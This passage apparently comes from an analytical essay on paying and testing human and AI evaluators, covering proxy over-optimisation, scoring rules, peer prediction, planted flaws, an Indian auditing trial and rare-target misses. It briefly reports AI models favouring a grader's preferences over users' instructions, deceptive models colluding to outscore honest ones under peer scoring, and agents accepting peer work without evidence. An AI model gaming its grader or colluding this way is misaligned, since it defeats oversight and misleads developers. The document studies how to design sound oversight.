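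### Choosing between two graders

A company can choose the wrong grader even without noise or manipulation. Suppose it tests two graders on 1,000 answers, of which 195 contain a minor flaw and 5 contain a severe one. Neither grader raises false alarms.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor flaws missed | 40 | 10 |
| Severe flaws missed | 0 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 98.5% |
| Value captured, if a severe flaw counts 100 | 94% | 27% |

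Grader B has the higher accuracy but misses every severe flaw. With a weight of 100 for each severe flaw, the flaws are worth 195 + 500 = 695 in total. Grader A captures 155 + 500 = 655 of this, and grader B 185. Accuracy does not reflect this difference because the five severe flaws together can change it by only half a percentage point.

The exact weight hardly matters for this choice, because A is better whenever a severe flaw counts for more than six minor ones. But the weighting also assumes that all severe flaws are equally bad and that harms add up, so that missing five is five times as bad as missing one. It credits the grader with preventing all of the harm, although the developer might ignore a report or find the flaw some other way. And somebody must already know which answers contain severe flaws, so the test can't reward a grader for finding a kind of flaw that the test's designers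 never thought of.

Five severe flaws are also too few to measure a grader well. A grader with a 55% chance of catching each one will catch all five about one time in twenty. If the company tests 100 such graders, it should expect about five to have a perfect record on severe flaws. Weighting by severity therefore corrects the metric but strengthens the regressional mechanism, unless the company also collects more severe examples.

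### Objectives that omit something valuable

Accuracy gives severity very little weight, and many metrics give it none. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that keeps optimising an objective that includes only some of the L attributes of the world that people care about. Resources are limited, so at some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

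They prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is then at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that counts towards the score. The loss can be as large as you like if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and a further condition, compactness, holds. Compactness roughly means that nobody can keep changing the world in any direction without either running out of resources or making things very bad.

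In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Neth accepts the result about omitted attributes but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Compactness doesn't guarantee harm, because an omitted attribute may have a minimum that stops it from falling far. It also rules out any measure of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can fail in those cases too.

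One of Neth's numerical examples is easy to adapt to an evaluator. Let x be the evaluator's coverage of routine flaws and y her coverage of severe ones, and suppose that the true value of her work is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and her resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Her work is most valuable at about 3.3 on each, for a total of 6.6. If her employer rewards only x, she ends up at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is worse than before if she started at 3 on each, a total of 6, but slightly better if she started at 2 on each, a total of 4.

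Neth proposes two conditions instead. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, is that the best achievable state never has all the omitted features at their minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best result. The stronger one, Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and reducing it to the minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. If this holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

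Actual Balance seems plausible for AI evaluation. In the invented example of the forty-hour week, searching for severe flaws was the better use of time on average, so an evaluator who spends even one hour a week on it would do worse if she gave up that hour. But Neth's results describe only where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there, and an employer may never optimise that far.

### When a proxy is good enough

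An evaluator who starts at 2 on each kind of coverage has spare resources. She can raise x from 2 to 4 without reducing y, which increases the value of her work from 4 to 6. To raise x further, to 4.25, she must cut y from 2 to 0, and the value falls to 4.25. Mild pressure on the proxy therefore produces most of the possible increase in the score, and the last small increase causes nearly all the loss of value.

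Neth agrees that proxies can be useful, since measuring true value costs money and may be impossible. Measuring and maximising true value makes sense only if it costs less than the loss from using the proxy. If the employer in the example stops at x = 4, she loses only about 0.6 compared with the best possible result, so it isn't worth spending more than that on a perfect metric. If she continues as far as she can, she loses 2.4.

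Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which stood for true value.

They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores followed

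best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The gold score rises at first, peaks and then declines, while the proxy score generally keeps climbing. For best-of-n, the formula puts the peak at d = α/2β, and all the gains are gone at twice that distance.

Reaching these distances with best-of-n takes many samples. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so if the peak were at d = 2, a developer would reach it by choosing the best of about 150 answers and lose all the gains by choosing the best of about 24 million. A company that picks the best of ten graders is probably in little danger from this kind of failure, but reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started. To test the best-of-n formula, Gao and colleagues fitted it to data up to n = 1,000 and correctly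 predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that larger proxy models and more training data reduced over-optimisation. A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the trade-off and acted much like stopping training early. The paper attributes part of α to the regressional mechanism and most of β, which causes the decline, to the extremal one. It also calculates that, under reinforcement learning and if the constants stay the same, collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy k times during optimisation would add β·d·log k to the final gold score.

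Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for the adversarial mechanism and warned that the curves might break down once models could manipulate a grader. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied more recent models that increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over the user's instructions, which suggests that this warning now matters. Gao and colleagues' experiment also optimised answers against a grader, so it can't show whether a grader trained on a distorted metric would follow the same curve.

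Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the objective before it stops working. They prove that a proxy improves true value near the starting point if it covers the attributes that currently matter most and the system wastes no resources. People can then choose a new proxy and repeat the process. Neth objects that people would need to know how much each attribute matters at every step, and they turned to a proxy because they couldn't measure such things. Using several proxies at once helps, but they may all omit the same thing.

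Neth more modestly suggests that people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better one. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell when the effects are delayed, as they often are when evaluators miss severe flaws. Gao and colleagues could see where the true score peaked only because they could check a gold model at every step.

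## Theory of paying inspectors whose findings cannot be checked

A company that hires an evaluator usually has no gold model to check her reports against. It may learn the truth months later, only for the few cases it can afford to check, or never. Economists have designed payments for each of these situations. Under most of them, an evaluator who has already searched earns more by reporting honestly. Getting her to search is harder, because searching takes time and nobody can see whether she did it.

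### If the truth arrives later

Suppose an evaluator reports a probability p that a model has a particular severe flaw, and the company later finds out whether it does. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which she expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she really believes. The quadratic rule, for example, pays

K · (1 − (o − p)²),

where o is 1 if the flaw exists and 0 if it doesn't, and K sets the stakes. If she believes the probability is b, her expected payment is K·(1 − b(1 − p)² − (1 − b)p²), which is largest at p = b. The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true outcome, is also proper, but it has no limit on the penalty for calling a real flaw impossible.

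A proper rule also gives her some reason to search, because better information raises her expected score. Suppose one model in ten has the flaw, and a search finds it 60% of the time when present. Without searching, she reports 10% and expects 0.910·K. If she searches, she reports 100% after a find and about 4% otherwise, and expects 0.962·K. If the search costs her 30, it is worthwhile only if K is at least 580. If only one model in a hundred has the flaw, K must exceed 5,000.

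A company that worries more about misses than false alarms might multiply the penalty by 100 whenever the flaw turns out to be real. The rule is then no longer proper, because an evaluator who believes the flaw is real with probability b does best by reporting 100b/(100b + 1 − b). If she believes the probability is 1%, she reports about 50%. It is safer to raise K for every question about severe flaws before anyone knows the answers.

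Scoring rules work only if the truth is eventually observed, which may not happen if a developer fixes a flaw before release. A company could instead ask inspectors to predict something it will certainly observe, such as whether a second, longer search will find a severe flaw.

### Scoring reports against other reports

If the company never learns whether a report was correct, it can still compare reports with one another. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score each evaluator's report against other evaluators' reports. The simplest rule pays an evaluator when her report matches that of a randomly chosen peer, and it works badly for severe flaws. Suppose each evaluator who searches has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw. One who finds it expects a peer to report it 30% of the time and a clean result 70% of the time. She therefore earns more by reporting a clean result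 herself, even if all her peers are honest.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a rule, the Peer Truth Serum, that deals with this by dividing the reward for a match by how common the answer usually is. If evaluators report this flaw in 2% of cases, a match on the flaw pays 1/0.02 = 50 and a match on a clean result pays 1/0.98, or about 1.02. An evaluator who found the flaw expects 15 for reporting it and 0.71 for hiding it. One who searched and found nothing expects 1.01 for a clean report and 0.71 for inventing the flaw. Both do best by telling the truth if their peers do too. But if they all agreed to report the flaw in every case, each would earn 50 per case until the company updated its 2% figure.

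The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks evaluators to supply the expected frequencies themselves. Each one gives an answer k and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. Her score is

log(x̄_k / ȳ_k) + Σ_j x̄_j · log(y_j / x̄_j),

where x̄_j is the share of the group that gave answer j, ȳ_j is the group's average prediction of that share (a geometric mean) and y_j is her own prediction. The first part is positive if her answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part is a penalty for predicting badly.

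Suppose 10 out of 100 evaluators report a severe flaw, and everyone had predicted that 2 would. On the first part of the score, those ten each get log(0.10/0.02) ≈ 1.61 and the other ninety each get log(0.90/0.98) ≈ −0.09. Everyone also loses 0.08 for the poor prediction. A small minority can therefore outscore the majority, which is what a company looking for severe flaws wants. If everyone reports a clean result and predicts it with certainty, everyone scores zero.

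The guarantee of honesty holds only for very large groups. A company may have just three outside evaluators. It can easily sample an automated grader a hundred times, but the samples share the same blind spots, so a flaw the grader can't detect will not appear as a surprising minority answer.

### Agreement on a cheap signal

Peer prediction assumes that the only thing evaluators have in common is the information the company wants. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, drop this assumption. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length, formatting and grammar, which takes almost no effort. If all the other students only glance, a student who reads carefully does more work and matches their grades less often.

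Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown consider payment rules that use only the evaluators' reports and don't depend on knowing how their information is distributed. They prove that for any such rule, there is some setting in which every evaluator would be better off if they all skipped the careful work. If a careful signal and a low-effort one have the same statistical pattern across evaluators, the rule pays the same for both, so everyone is better off by the effort saved when all use the low-effort one. This doesn't mean that evaluators will always settle on the low-effort signal. The paper cites several experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

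Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose comparing some reports with a trusted evaluation and paying a constant amount for the rest. The trusted evaluation can come from a back-check, an independent second inspection of a randomly chosen case, as in a field trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. The payment for a checked report is 1 if it matches the trusted one, minus 1 if the evaluator's report on a different case matches the trusted report on a third case. An evaluator who calls everything "fine" gains nothing on average, because she is equally likely to receive the reward and the penalty.

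If a careful report costs c in effort, careful work pays when the probability of a check is at least

c / (expected checked reward if careful − expected checked reward if lazy).

If careful work costs an evaluator 6 and earns her 60 more than lazy work on a checked report, the company must check 10% of reports. Now suppose the company replaces the constant payment with 40 for matching a peer. If everyone else uses the same low-effort signal, a lazy evaluator always matches, while a careful one who matches half the time loses an average of 20 on each unchecked report. She gains from being careful only if 60p − 20(1 − p) is at least 6, so the company must check at least 32.5% of reports. These numbers are mine, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove a more general result. For every peer-prediction rule they knew of that met their conditions, adding it to spot checks never lowered the number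 of checks needed to make honest work the best arrangement for everyone.

This result suggests that using peer prediction is worse than not using it when a company can check some reports. But the result treats rewards as free, as grades or points are, and counts only the cost of checks. It also assumes that the trusted evaluator is accurate enough for comparisons with her reports to reward care. If she usually misses a severe flaw, an evaluator who found it will fail the comparison, so the company would need to let that evaluator show her evidence.

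### Graders scored on agreement

Automated graders also share easily detected signals, such as an answer's length, its confident tone or a keyword from the rubric. Graders don't get tired, but training can make them rely on such a signal long before they learn to spot subtle flaws. Training either of the two BAITBENCH judges to match the other would have reinforced the errors they shared.

Agreement among graders can also be low at first, which leaves plenty of room to raise it without improving the grades. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.235 among four open-weight judge models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Judges also changed their ratings of the same answer after seeing peer context, some in opposite directions. A company that wants to learn from agreement should therefore keep graders from seeing each other's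 work.

*PROVE* (2026) examines AI agents that must decide whether to accept a peer's work, and finds that accepting it without evidence maximises their reward. Penalising harmful acceptances helps only if the penalty is large enough. In a simple version of the problem, the reward is 1 for accepting correct work, −λ for accepting bad work and 0 for refusing. If the peer is right with probability p, blind acceptance has a higher expected reward than refusing unless λ is at least p/(1 − p), which is 9 for a peer that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. In the environment that *PROVE* studies, the penalty must exceed about 11. The better the peer's record, the harder it is to make checking worthwhile, and severe flaws are often rare exceptions in a good record. *PROVE* proposes rewarding agents for following rules about evidence instead of for outcomes.

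The problem begins when somebody rewards graders for agreeing. Peer scores themselves can be informative. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve AI agents wrote tasks, answered them and judged each other. Their peer scores aligned strongly with labelled accuracy on two benchmarks, although visible identity and presentation order affected the scores.

### Peer prediction with language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested more elaborate peer-prediction rules on language models. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked a judge model whether two responses came from the same source, such as the same article, instead of which response was better. The score is the judge's true positive rate plus its true negative rate, minus 1. If an agent distorts or omits what it read, its response should be harder to match with an honest one.

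Robertson and Koyejo tested this on translation, summarisation and academic peer review, with some agents prompted to distort the content or make little effort. They measured how often a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one problematic response, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new method scored 0.73 on average and the ordinary judge 0.66, although the ordinary judge also had a reference text. When they altered the surface of summaries, for instance by changing letter case, the new method stayed above 0.70 while the ordinary judge fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. On peer review, the task most like AI evaluation, the new method scored only 0.54.

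Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another participant's answer:

log Pr(other answer | this answer) − log Pr(other answer).

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Further training on this score recovered most of the loss, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. A weak expert often worked better than a strong one, probably because it relied more on the answer it was shown. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers scored lower on average than incorrect ones, and an ordinary judge of the same size did much better.

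The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. When two or more of the four participants were deceptive, they outscored the honest ones under the 7-billion-parameter expert. A much smaller expert was less vulnerable to this, but Qiu and colleagues have no guarantee against collusion.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to adopt the user's opinion. For each true-or-false question, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote 64 answers, each with a prediction of how people would answer, and the serum scored them against each other. The share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The user's opinion is a low-effort signal common to all 64 answers,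 so these results are some evidence that training need not lead a model to rely on such a signal.

When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction part of the score, the model converged on a single answer. Even the full reward had little effect on true-or-false test results for three of the five models. They ran each setup only once, and training cost about eighty times as much as two methods that used correct answers. The Peer Truth Serum worked about as well as the full reward, but a "robust" version of the Bayesian truth serum, with stronger guarantees for small groups, did not work. They conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers causes the improvement. If so, it could also help graders report unusual flaws, but they did not test this.

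The theorems behind all three methods describe an agent that already has an answer and may distort it. They don't address Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's objection, which concerns an agent that never does the work to get an answer. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge a related gap, which is that agents could raise their scores by adding useless details that overlap with other responses.

### Planted flaws

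An employer can also create a fact that only the employer knows. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows how to hold a monitor responsible for monitoring when the work takes effort and nobody else can observe it. In an example from the 2010 working paper of the same title, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him more for one answer, whether a match or a mismatch, he will give that answer without counting. If she pays him the same for either answer, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

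Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage. Airport supervisors similarly test screeners by inserting images of bombs into the X-rays they check.

For an AI evaluator, the equivalent is a planted flaw, a known defect that someone inserts on purpose to see whether she finds it. Let q be the share of cases with a planted flaw, d the increase in her chance of finding it if she searches properly, and c the cost of the search. If she earns a bonus B for each planted flaw she finds, searching raises her expected bonus by q·d·B. She will search if this is at least c, so the company needs

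B ≥ c / (q·d).

With q = 5%, d = 0.6 and c = 30, the bonus must be at least 30/0.03 = 1,000. Over 100 cases, she would spend 3,000 on searching and, on average, find three of the five planted flaws and earn 3,000. Planting flaws in 1% of cases would raise the minimum bonus to 5,000 but leave the average payment unchanged. An evaluator who dislikes risk would need a larger bonus. A company that can't pay a bonus above 400 would have to plant flaws in at least 12.5% of cases.

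This calculation assumes that the evaluator must show evidence, such as a prompt that reliably triggers the flaw. Bob only reports "mismatch" or "no mismatch", so Ann must also discourage him from guessing "mismatch" every night. An AI company in Ann's position would need to pay about 53 for a clean report on each case without a planted flaw, in addition to the 1,000 bonus. Rahman's own version assumes perfect detection and needs payments of c/q and c/(1 − q), or 600 and about 32 here.

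The condition fails if she can recognise planted flaws with little effort. Suppose they share a style, so a quick scan that costs 5 finds half of them. At a bonus of 1,000, after costs, the scan earns her 20 on average and the full search earns nothing. For the full search to earn her as much as the scan, the company would have to raise the bonus to (30 − 5)/(0.05 × (0.6 − 0.5)) = 5,000. If the scan finds as many planted flaws as the full search, no bonus can make the full search worthwhile.

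Planted flaws that evaluators can recognise can do more harm if the company also pays for clean reports. An evaluator who knows that a flaw is real rather than planted would then lose 53 by reporting it. The company should pay for confirmed real flaws too, so that she never gains by working out which kind she has found. It should also vary the number of planted flaws in each case, because if there is never more than one, she can stop looking as soon as she finds it.

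Even well-disguised planted flaws can differ from real ones. If a company plants only jailbreaks, its evaluators will become good at finding jailbreaks and may neglect signs that a model is deceiving its developers. The detection gain d then measures skill at finding the planted kind of flaw, and the company learns little about the chance of finding the real flaws it fears most. The company also can't plant kinds of flaws that nobody has imagined. Researchers who test auditing agents on models with planted behaviours have the same difficulty interpreting their results.

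The arrangement also depends on secrecy. Rahman's monitor and worker could both avoid effort if the worker told the monitor what the employer had asked him to do. In AI evaluation, a developer's engineer could tip off the evaluator about the planted flaws. Rahman also argues that the person under inspection shouldn't run the scheme, because he could avoid paying the monitor by not committing the violation. By that reasoning, a developer that had to pay the bonuses would have a reason to plant fewer flaws than it promised, so an outside body should plant them.

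The outside body may then need checking too. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of monitors who each watch the next, have no ethical motives and can strike corrupt deals with their neighbours. Monitoring then fails unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. This is a worst case, because real evaluators have some professional conscience, but it suggests that adding another layer of checkers won't help much if each layer can bargain with the next.

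### What each payment does

The table compares the usual ways of paying an evaluator who cares only about money and effort.

| Payment | Misses | False alarms | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per finding | Few easy flaws, many severe ones | Many, unless someone checks each report | She gains by inventing findings or splitting one into several |
| By severity | Fewer severe ones, if the prize covers a long search | Fewer trivial reports, more inflated ones | She gains by exaggerating harm |
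| For a clean report | Very many | Almost none | She gains by hiding what she finds |
| Deferred, and lost if a missed flaw surfaces | Fewer, if failures surface and someone can trace them | Many, if any warning protects her | She gains by warning about everything |
| Flat fee | Many, because searching earns nothing | Few | She gains nothing by lying |
| Flat fee plus a bonus for planted flaws | Fewer, for flaws that resemble the planted ones | Few, if she must show evidence | She gains by reporting whatever she can't tell from a plant |

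Paying by severity uses the same formula as planting, except that the company can't choose q. If one model in a thousand has a severe flaw and a search finds it 60% of the time, the prize must be at least 30/(0.001 × 0.6) = 50,000. To set the prize, the company would also have to know how rare the flaw is, whereas with planting it sets the rate itself.

Deferred payment adds another uncertainty, because a missed flaw may not come to light before the payment date. Suppose that 5% of models have a severe flaw, a search costs the evaluator 30 and finds the flaw 60% of the time, and a missed flaw has a 20% chance of coming to light in time. For the search to be worth its cost, she must stand to lose at least 30/(0.05 × 0.6 × 0.2) = 5,000 if a missed flaw is discovered, and more if she discounts money that arrives years later. A small organisation may be unable to wait years for payment.

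A flat fee leads to many misses in this table partly because the modeled evaluator has no conscience. For the motivated professional in the section on economic theory, a flat fee did nearly as well as the best bonus. A flat fee also protects her willingness to report bad news, but only if nobody else can punish her for it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies what an employer can infer from a monitor's unverifiable reports when others can intimidate the monitor. A developer that controls access to its next model can intimidate an evaluator without changing her fee, by threatening to withhold that access.

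When a grader is trained with a method that ignores the overall size of rewards, the developer can't make up for planting few flaws by raising the reward for finding them. It can instead plant flaws in half the training cases, since tests are easy to copy. But the grader may then learn to expect flaws in half of all answers and raise far too many false alarms in ordinary use, where severe flaws are rare. The developer would also have to penalise false alarms and check the grader on cases where flaws are as rare as in ordinary use.

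## Controlled experiments with human auditors and screeners

Most of the payment schemes in the previous section work only if inspectors care about a modest chance that somebody will check their work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on working environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and also changed who chose and paid them (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Those auditors knew what they were supposed to measure and could easily have measured it. Psychologists have studied a different failure, in which people honestly looking for something miss it because it is rare. AI evaluators could be prone to both failures.

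### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme's rules let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports and barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

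The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 in the old system and put 233, chosen at random, into a reformed one for 2009 and 2010. In the reformed system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
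- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The accuracy score depended on the size of the gap between the two readings, so an auditor lost more for hiding a large violation than for hiding a slight one. An AI evaluator scored only on whether a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict matched a back-check would have no such reason to take special care over the worst cases.

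Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system so they could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
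| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The back-check readings did not bunch just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law demanded, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were. In the old system, 59% of back-checked dust readings were over the limit, while auditors reported only 7%. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. So these auditors concealed violations, but they also seem to have skipped the work and reported whatever would attract the least attention.

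Nine of 42 audit firms worked in both systems at once in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked in the reformed system. This is good evidence that incentives changed the reports, and that the reform didn't simply attract more honest auditors. When the researchers compared each firm's reports with back-checks, a stricter test on a much smaller sample, the estimate was in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12).

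### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants in the reformed system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants.

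The regulator's pattern of penalties probably explains this. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. An honest report therefore put the worst polluters at much greater risk of these penalties than other plants. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings because the plants had long records of violations.

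The reform did the most good where the harm was greatest, which is encouraging for anyone worried about severe findings. But better reporting had this effect only because a regulator was ready to punish what the auditors reported. An AI developer that can ignore a severe finding without penalty has less reason to respond to it.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial can't show for certain which parts of the reform had an effect, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. The researchers judged their sample too small to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, a fixed fee from a central fund doesn't help much if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

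The accuracy bonus is the easiest part of the reform to isolate because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution in the reformed system had been falling through the first year, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also showed each auditor how the formula scored her first-year readings, so some of the increase may come from the feedback instead of the money.

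I also doubt that money alone was responsible, because the bonus was too small. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant and taking and analysing the samples cost about 26,000 rupees per audit, but the highest fee was only 17,500 rupees more than the lowest. An auditor who cared only about that difference would have skipped the visit and accepted the lowest fee. Those who did the work must have had other reasons, such as professional pride or fear of losing their certificates or their place in the scheme.

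There is also tentative evidence that auditors respond to the risk of detection even when no bonus depends on it. Near the end of the trial, audit firms reported more accurately on plants in the old system if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, perhaps because they realised that those plants could now be back-checked too.

Increasing government inspections did less. In a second experiment alongside the audit trial, retired officials roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a preliminary analysis for the trial's funder, reports more citations but no significant fall in pollution. More frequent inspections seem to have been a weak remedy when what happened after them stayed the same.

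Two years may also be too short to reveal how people would game the new system. Duflo and colleagues mention that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Under either system, roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and there is some sign that especially dirty plants were more likely not to submit. This problem would probably be worse in a voluntary scheme for AI companies.

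### Missing what is rare

The hardest part of AI evaluation is more like screening luggage for weapons, where nearly every bag is harmless, than like measuring pollution, where a second team can repeat the reading.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to a summary by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

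One objection is that people who press "absent" hundreds of times in a row start to press it out of habit, and know at once that they have made a mistake. Letting people correct their last answer does recover many of the misses in some simple tasks, but many remain in harder ones, including a simulation of airport screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* therefore treats habit as a cause only in some circumstances.

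The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added a set of mammograms to a clinic's normal workload and also showed them to specialists in a separate session where cancers were common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the separate session. The researchers chose the cases for the study, so 30% isn't the clinic's normal miss rate. But Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity could account for about half of the cancers missed in screening.

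How often a particular kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear in general. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* uses data from millions of trials of *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them only 27% of the time. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An evaluator who finds common flaws every day could therefore still be bad at spotting a kind she almost never sees.

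Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One influential account is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses to drifting attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. The explanations suggest different remedies, since an employer can schedule breaks for screeners whose attention drifts but needs to change the rewards of those who are too reluctant to report a target.

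### Attempts at a cure

Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. Making people wait before they answer doesn't eliminate it, and neither does splitting the display in half or showing people which areas they haven't looked at yet. Experiments with a second reader have given mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven manipulations, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets. Short bursts of trials with common targets and immediate feedback did so, but they also increased false alarms.

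Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread these extra trials through the whole task instead. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In each block, 25 of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In the test condition, some students also saw 50 "probe" displays, which all contained a T and were followed by feedback. This raised the share of displays containing a T from 10% to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms, which stayed around 2% or lower throughout.

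A second experiment, with 160 students, is more worrying for AI evaluation. It had two rare targets, a T and an O. When every probe contained a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse happened when every probe contained an O. The less often a target appeared in the probes, the less students improved at finding it.

Becker and colleagues then tracked people's eyes, using probes that showed one letter 80% of the time. Overall, people found 76% of the targets with probes and 68% without. But before deciding that a display contained no target, they looked at about the same number of items, 16.8 of 24 with probes and 16.5 without. They looked first at items that resembled the more common probe. In this experiment, probes changed where people looked but did not make them search more thoroughly.

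This supports the earlier worry that a company that plants only jailbreaks will train its evaluators to find jailbreaks. Planting a few flaws of each kind seems better than planting many of one kind, because probes helped somewhat even with a target that made up 20% of them. But these experiments suggest that planting flaws won't help evaluators much with kinds the company didn't plant.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases as probes did not improve sensitivity over the simpler method of having two people read each image.

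### Threat image projection

Airports have used a similar method for years. Threat image projection is software that inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags while screeners work. When a screener spots one, the software notifies her it was fictitious. Many countries require airports to use this software to keep screeners alert and measure their performance.

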